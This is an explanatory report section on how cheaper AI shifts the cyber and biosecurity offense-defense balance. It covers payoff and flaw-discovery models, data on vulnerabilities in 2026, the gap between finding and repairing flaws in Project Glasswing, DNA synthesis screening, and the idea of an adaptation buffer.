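| Small groups inside a state | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured |

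## What cheaper AI does for defenders

AI may also help the targets of all these actors. How much harm follows when attacks become cheaper depends partly on how far defenders' costs fall and how attackers respond to the defences. For example, if ladders became ten times cheaper, burglars could reach more upstairs windows. But if window locks also became ten times cheaper, more households would fit them, and some burglars would try the door instead.

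### When both sides' costs fall

Guo and colleagues describe this with a simple model. An attacker spends C_A trying to take something worth V, and the defender spends C_D protecting it. The attacker's chance of success, p, rises with C_A and falls with C_D. The expected payoffs are

attacker: p·V − C_A

defender: −p·V − C_D

The attacker goes ahead if p, the chance that the attack succeeds despite the owner's protection, is greater than C_A/V, where C_A is the cost of the attack and V is the value of the target. In this model an undefended owner loses everything, so protection is worth buying if p is less than 1 − C_D/V, where C_D is the cost of protection. Suppose a thief spends £1,000 trying to steal a £10,000 painting, the owner spends £3,000 guarding it, and the theft has a 25 per cent chance of success. The thief expects to gain £1,500 after costs. The owner expects to lose £5,500,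 including the cost of the guards, compared with £10,000 if the painting were unguarded.

Guo and colleagues don't give a formula for p. Economists often use the attacker's share of total spending, C_A/(C_A + C_D), which gives the 25 per cent in this example. The table keeps both budgets fixed and shows what happens when AI makes some of the work ten times cheaper. It measures each budget by what the same work would have cost before AI.

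| What gets ten times cheaper | Attacker's £1,000 buys | Defender's £3,000 buys | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,000 of work | £3,000 of work | 25% |
| All the work on both sides | £10,000 | £30,000 | 25% |
| All the attacker's work, a third of the defender's | £10,000 | £4,290 | 70% |
| A third of the attacker's work, all the defender's | £1,430 | £30,000 | 5% |

If AI lowers costs equally for attackers and defenders, an attack's chance of success doesn't change. The side that can hand more of its work to AI gains an advantage.

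Attacks can still increase when costs fall equally for both sides. If both sides do the same work as before and keep the savings, the attack costs £100 and still works a quarter of the time. It is now profitable to attack anything worth more than £400, down from £4,000. People with possessions worth £1,000 now have to pay for protection they didn't need before.

Guo and colleagues (2025) expected attackers to gain more in the short term. An attacker can usually try again after their AI makes a mistake, but a mistake by a defender's AI may shut down a hospital's computers. Defenders also have to install their fixes, which took an average of 471 days in hospital systems. In the longer term, Guo and colleagues thought the advantage might pass to defenders, who could get new models early and use AI to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw.

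### Why more investment can help attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It examines what happens when both sides invest more, starting with armies. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it. In 1940, Germany invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that covered only part of the frontier. A wall along the whole border may stop the invasion, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value.

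Undiscovered software flaws work in much the same way. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws the attacker can use is, on average,

A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
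|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once each side finds more than half, better tools help the defender, because the defender leaves fewer and fewer flaws for the attacker to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can fully protect any one weak point and can eventually protect them all, but leaves exploitable gaps until then. They thought defence against drone swarms might fit this pattern, but missile defence probably would not.

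The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do so every day. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. That would favour defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already repaired. Guo and colleagues suggest that the randomness in AI's output could instead lead the two sides to different flaws. Data on how often separate AI searches find the same flaw would help settle this.

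In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe warn that people have been bad at predicting shifts in the balance between attack and defense. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made attacking much harder.

### Attackers who adapt

A lock that keeps burglars out this year may not do so once they have studied it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model in which the chance of a breach is

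q = q₀·h / [q₀·h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ·d·s)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. d is the defender's investment in AI, and s is the amount of threat information the defender can act on. δ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which falls as attackers learn to get round it. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.

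The figures below are invented. They assume that q₀ is 10 per cent, that AI doubles the strength of an attack, and that d·s is 9, with δ starting at 1.

| Situation | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10% |
| Only the defender uses AI | 1.1% |
| Both use it, but attackers don't adapt | 2.2% |
| Attackers adapt and δ falls by two-thirds | 5.3% |
| The defender also has to spread the same attention over ten entry points | 15% at each |
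| What the defender learns at one entry point is half as useful at the others | 7.7% at each |
| What the defender learns at one entry point is fully useful at all of them | 5.3% at each |

Attackers adapt to defences, which undoes part of the defender's investment, and they gain more from adapting when there is more defence to get round. Sharing information across systems makes up for some of the loss. For example, a company's security team might watch email, laptops and cloud accounts, and when it notices something odd in an email, it can look for the same intruder on the laptops. In this example, even if what the team learns from one system is only half as useful on the others, sharing it removes about three-quarters of the damage done by spreading the team's attention.

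Bono proves this only for one organisation sharing information internally, and doesn't include the cost of sharing. The result also depends on how much a team's attention is diluted as it watches more entry points, and an automated system may watch ten nearly as well as one. Bono offers an economic argument, but no proof, for sharing between organisations. A bank that reports a new fraud helps every other bank but gains little itself, so banks will probably share too little. They may also spend too much on private defences, some of which only divert the attacker to somebody else.

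### Organisations that are slow to update

Attackers who fail to breach well-defended companies may turn to "trailing-edge organizations" (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*), which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password.

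Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been fairly sensible. Vulnerable companies greatly outnumbered skilled attackers, so most escaped attention, much as Herley's work on targeted attacks would predict. But late updates have sometimes done great damage. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it cost more than $4 billion. That same year, the credit agency Equifax began applying an urgent fix within days but missed one old application, and attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended that Equifax keep a proper list of its equipment and automate its updates.

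AI puts organisations that are slow to install fixes at greater risk in two ways. Cheaper attacks make more of them worth attacking, and attackers can exploit a flaw sooner after a fix comes out. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and now need five. A company that installs fixes after a week used to be safe and is now exposed for two days per flaw. A company that takes 60 days used to be exposed for 30 days and is now exposed for 55. If software makers then publish twice as many fixes, both companies' total exposure doubles, but the quick company can eliminate its exposure by updating two days sooner.

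This fits some of the evidence from 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers attributed the year's rise in exploited flaws to attackers exploiting high-risk ones faster, not to many previously unknown flaws. They thought attackers might be finding AI more useful for flaws that software makers had already fixed, which still leave people exposed if they haven't installed the fixes.

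Large organisations provide some protection to small ones. A plumber whose email runs on Google's servers benefits from Google's security team without hiring anyone. But many organisations also run their own older systems, which no outside supplier updates.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push it towards defence either way. This is partly right, since the answer may differ between a large bank and a small hospital. However, anyone deciding whether to release a tool that finds flaws still needs to estimate whether attackers or defenders will use it better.

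### Software flaws in 2026

Records of software flaws offer a partial test of these ideas. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. It also reports that another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher said that searches using AI were behind most of what the company was seeing.

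A rise in recorded flaws doesn't necessarily mean that software is less secure. Most of these flaws were probably there already, and a software maker can't repair one until somebody finds it. The number of flaws that attackers use matters more for harm. VulnCheck found that the share exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent. On the second tracker's counts, that is about 670 flaws in 2025 and 1,370 in 2026, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws doubled.

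Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026) describes an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research arm, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

| Count | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's share, with the second tracker's counts | Doubled | Doubled, to about 1,370 |
| Talos | Up 105% on a year earlier | Additions to a US government list up 37% |
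| Google | Monthly total doubled between January and August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures work out at about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up about two-thirds from 11 in 2025. The three counts use different definitions, which is why one total is about ten times another. All three show that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, and two suggest that exploitation grew more slowly than discovery. The share of 2026 flaws that attackers have exploited could still rise, because they have had little time to use those published in the autumn.

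None of these counts measures harm. WannaCry relied mainly on one flaw, while many exploited flaws probably affect a few companies each. Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft's October update covered, but a single flaw in Windows can put a great many computers at risk.

Because only a small share of flaws is exploited, defenders could also safely leave most of them until later if they knew which ones mattered. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of exploitation and by what a company stands to lose, as well as by severity rating. A company that can repair only 50 flaws a month gains more from identifying the 50 that matter most than from a longer list of flaws.

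Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. This resembles the lower half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, where defenders start to run out of flaws to find. This helps defenders only if they fix enough of the flaws.

### Why finding is cheaper than repairing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. It also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of that ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the 5,083 flaws were fixed.

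The gap between findings and fixes was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September but only 15 fixes. The ledger held 37,966 findings in total, most of which Anthropic had not yet made public.

These figures understate what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Developers have also had little time to fix recently reported flaws. Even so, the ledger covers open-source software, which volunteers often maintain in their spare time and many companies build into their own products.

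AI is unusually well suited to finding software flaws. A company can run thousands of searches at once, and wrong answers matter little until a person has to read them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

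A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and however well an AI writes it, someone still has to install it on every affected computer. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six complex flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely managed a complete repair, often fixing only part of the problem and sometimes changing how the program behaved. The six flaws were hard, the researchers work for a company that sells security products, and newer models have since overtaken both models tested, so the result may not hold for ordinary flaws or for the models of late 2026.

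This matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find, the number left for the attacker becomes

A × (1 − r·D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and defenders repair a quarter of those they find, an attacker has 44 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 75 when each side finds all 100. If defenders repair less than half of what they find, better tools for finding flaws never start to favour them. On this model, a cheaper way to repair flaws would now help defenders more than another way to find them.

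Attackers also face a bottleneck, because finding a flaw doesn't help them until they can exploit it. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Defenders still have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Defence against biological threats

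A software maker can patch a million computers overnight, but nobody can protect a million people from a biological agent that quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues explain that better AI may not be enough, because defenders with a very capable protein model might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

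During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. But design takes up little of the time needed to produce a vaccine. Scientists designed Moderna's vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. If AI had designed it in an hour, nearly all of those 11 months would have remained, because companies would still have had to test the vaccine on people and build factories.

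Other defences are also slow to build. Hospitals and sewage monitoring can detect an outbreak early, but the laboratories have to keep running in years without one. Masks and better ventilation can work against an unidentified disease if they are already in place. These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if no attack comes.

Screening DNA orders can stop a project before anyone gets hurt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls DNA synthesis a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This can hinder many harmful projects if they all need to order DNA.

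The rules differ between countries, and much of the screening is voluntary. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. Britain published guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but doesn't compel them. An American framework from the same year required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union.

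Biological attackers are slow too, so defenders may have longer to prepare than they do against hackers. A successful attack would also do much more harm, because a contagious disease spreads to people the attacker never targeted.

### The adaptation buffer

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time defenders have between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. As AI gets cheaper, stopping a dangerous capability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner therefore wants governments to expect such capabilities to spread and to use the buffer to prepare.

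In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by roughly five months. A company that installs updates within two weeks could complete about ten rounds of updates in that time, while the hospitals that took an average of 471 days would be less than a third of the way through one round. Project Glasswing tries to use this lead time, and its results suggest that five months is enough to find thousands of flaws but not to repair most of them. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that access has since widened, but that experts still regard repair as the bottleneck.

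There are several objections to relying on the buffer. It starts only when somebody outside the developer knows the capability exists, so a company that keeps quiet about a model uses up time defenders could have had. A state that steals the model doesn't have to wait for the buffer to end. An organisation that needs a year to respond to each new capability will also fall further behind if new ones arrive every few months.

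The most serious objection is that some threats may have no adequate defence, however long defenders have to prepare. In Bostrom's example of bombs made from household objects, ten years' warning would not make cities safe. People who think biological threats are like this will want to restrict the capability itself rather than rely on preparation.

The two approaches overlap, because restrictions that eventually fail can still give defenders more time to prepare. If a release policy delays a capability by six months, the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. A software company might use the time to repair the most dangerous flaws in its products, but a government that has yet to order masks or require DNA screening may be no better prepared when the delay ends.
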